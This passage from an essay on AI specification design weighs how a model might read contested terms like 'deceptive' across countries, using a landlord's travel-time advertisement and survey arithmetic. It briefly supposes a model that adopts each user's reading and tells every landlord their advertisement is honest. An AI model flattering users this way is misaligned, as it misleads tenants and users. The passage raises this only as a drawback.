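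However, the person who sets the reading may not be the one it protects. A lenient reading of "deceptive" helps the landlord and harms the tenants. Letting users set the reading therefore works better for words such as "vulgar" or "too formal" in a private conversation than for words meant to protect other people. The owner of a letting website may be better placed than the landlord to set the reading, because it wants tenants to trust its advertisements, but it still earns money from landlords.

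A model could also guess each user's reading and adopt it. If its guesses were perfect, it would never contradict anyone, so the figure in the last column of the table would fall to zero. But it would also tell every landlord that the advertisement they wanted was honest. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current instructions address a similar problem. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like the answer.

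Presenting a range of views works well when someone wants advice about the wording, but it does not settle whether the model should write the advertisement if the landlord insists. Sometimes the model can avoid the question by suggesting "five minutes by car", which few people would call deceptive. If the landlord refuses, the model has to write the original version or decline.

Answering at random is a poor way to make that decision. If the model called the advertisement deceptive 42.5% of the time, matching the worldwide share, it would contradict about 49% of users on average (2 × 0.425 × 0.575), compared with 42.5% if it always followed the overall majority. Two landlords could also make the same request and get different answers by chance. Distributional pluralism is more useful for showing how opinion is divided than for deciding a case.

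### More exact wording

A developer could avoid much of this disagreement by replacing "deceptive" with a narrower instruction, such as "Do not write a property advertisement that gives a travel time without the means of transport." People in P and Q may disagree about whether the advertisement is deceptive and still agree that it doesn't mention a car.

Hannikainen and colleagues' matching game gives this proposal some support, because players followed a rule's wording more closely when they had a reason to agree with each other. People who disagree about honesty could similarly use a precise rule to predict what a model will do. OpenAI made a comparable argument in 2025 when explaining why the Spec includes specific defaults. It said that working everything out from general principles for each request is impractical for the model and makes its behaviour less predictable.

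OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their honesty rules more exact, which settles some borderline cases. OpenAI's 2025 definition of misleading someone includes deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions with technically true statements. Under these rules, neither GPT nor Claude could itself answer as Johana did when she hid her date from her new boyfriend, whether or not users in a particular country would call her answer a lie.

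However, people can also disagree about the words in any definition. They can disagree about which omissions "materially" change someone's understanding, much as they disagree about what is deceptive. A narrower rule can also forbid harmless cases and allow harmful ones. The rule about travel times would forbid an advertisement in a village where everyone drives, but would allow a landlord to call the flat "a short trip from the station".

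These are the same conflicts between letter and purpose that arise with the guests in new shoes and muddy bare feet. OpenAI tells its model to respect both letter and purpose. In the 2025 version of its specification, a user's instruction conflicts with a higher-level one if it goes against "either the letter or the implied intent". This resembles the view of the "rule maximalists" in Almeida's thesis, who say that both guests broke the rule. This approach gives the model clearer guidance, but also settles in advance a question on which Dutch and Polish participants leaned in opposite directions.

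A developer also cannot foresee every case. Waismann's point about open texture applies especially to models, because people keep finding new uses for them. OpenAI's 2026 revision relies more on general values partly for this reason, and the company removed most of its detailed instructions about style. Exact rules are most useful for frequent cases that a developer understands well, such as property advertisements, and least useful for requests nobody has made before.

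Exact wording also does not make people agree with the outcome. If the developer adopts the rule about travel times, the model will refuse to write the advertisement, and 57.5% of users will still think it is not deceptive. But those users can see which rule the model followed and argue that the developer should change it. If the specification said only "deceptive", they might not know whether the developer had chosen this result or the model had learned it from its training data.

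### When does the model need to know what each country thinks?

Some of these proposals don't require a model to estimate national opinion. A developer that chooses one reading for everyone, or that prefers exact rules, can write them down. Surveys would help the developer find where people disagree, but the model would not need to estimate opinion when it answered a request. It also would not need to when a user or a website's owner states which reading to use.

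To follow the overall majority, the developer needs to know how opinion is divided among all its users, but not which country holds which view. Interpreting the specification separately for each country requires much more information, because someone has to determine the majority view in every country. Local surveys or panels could provide this for common cases. If the developer leaves it to the model, the model has to estimate the majority view in whichever country the prompt names, and current models' estimates are often inaccurate.

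Compression matters when it moves an estimate across 50%. Suppose the model's estimates for P and Q have the right midpoint but are half as far apart as the true figures. If 80% of users in P and 30% in Q consider the advertisement deceptive, the model would estimate 67.5% and 42.5%, and it would still get both majorities right. But if the true figures were 55% and 20%, the estimates would be about 46% and 29%. The model would then treat the advertisement as acceptable in both countries, and the developer would wrongly believe that it was applying a separate local reading in each.

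Getting the order of the countries wrong can do more damage. If the model mixed up P and Q, it would treat the advertisement as acceptable in P and deceptive in Q, contradicting 80% of users in P and 70% in Q. That is 72.5% of users overall, more than either worldwide reading would contradict.

Suppose the model either gets both countries right and contradicts 27.5% of users, or mixes them up and contradicts 72.5%. It would have to be right two-thirds of the time just to do as well as following the overall majority, which contradicts 42.5% (2/3 × 27.5% + 1/3 × 72.5% = 42.5%). The required accuracy would be different for other countries and cases, but a developer could calculate it from surveys on a sample of cases before letting a model choose national readings.

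Guessing what users mean from their personal details is even riskier, since the small model that Wang tested did this poorly. A developer that wants to respect differences within a country would do better to ask users what they mean.
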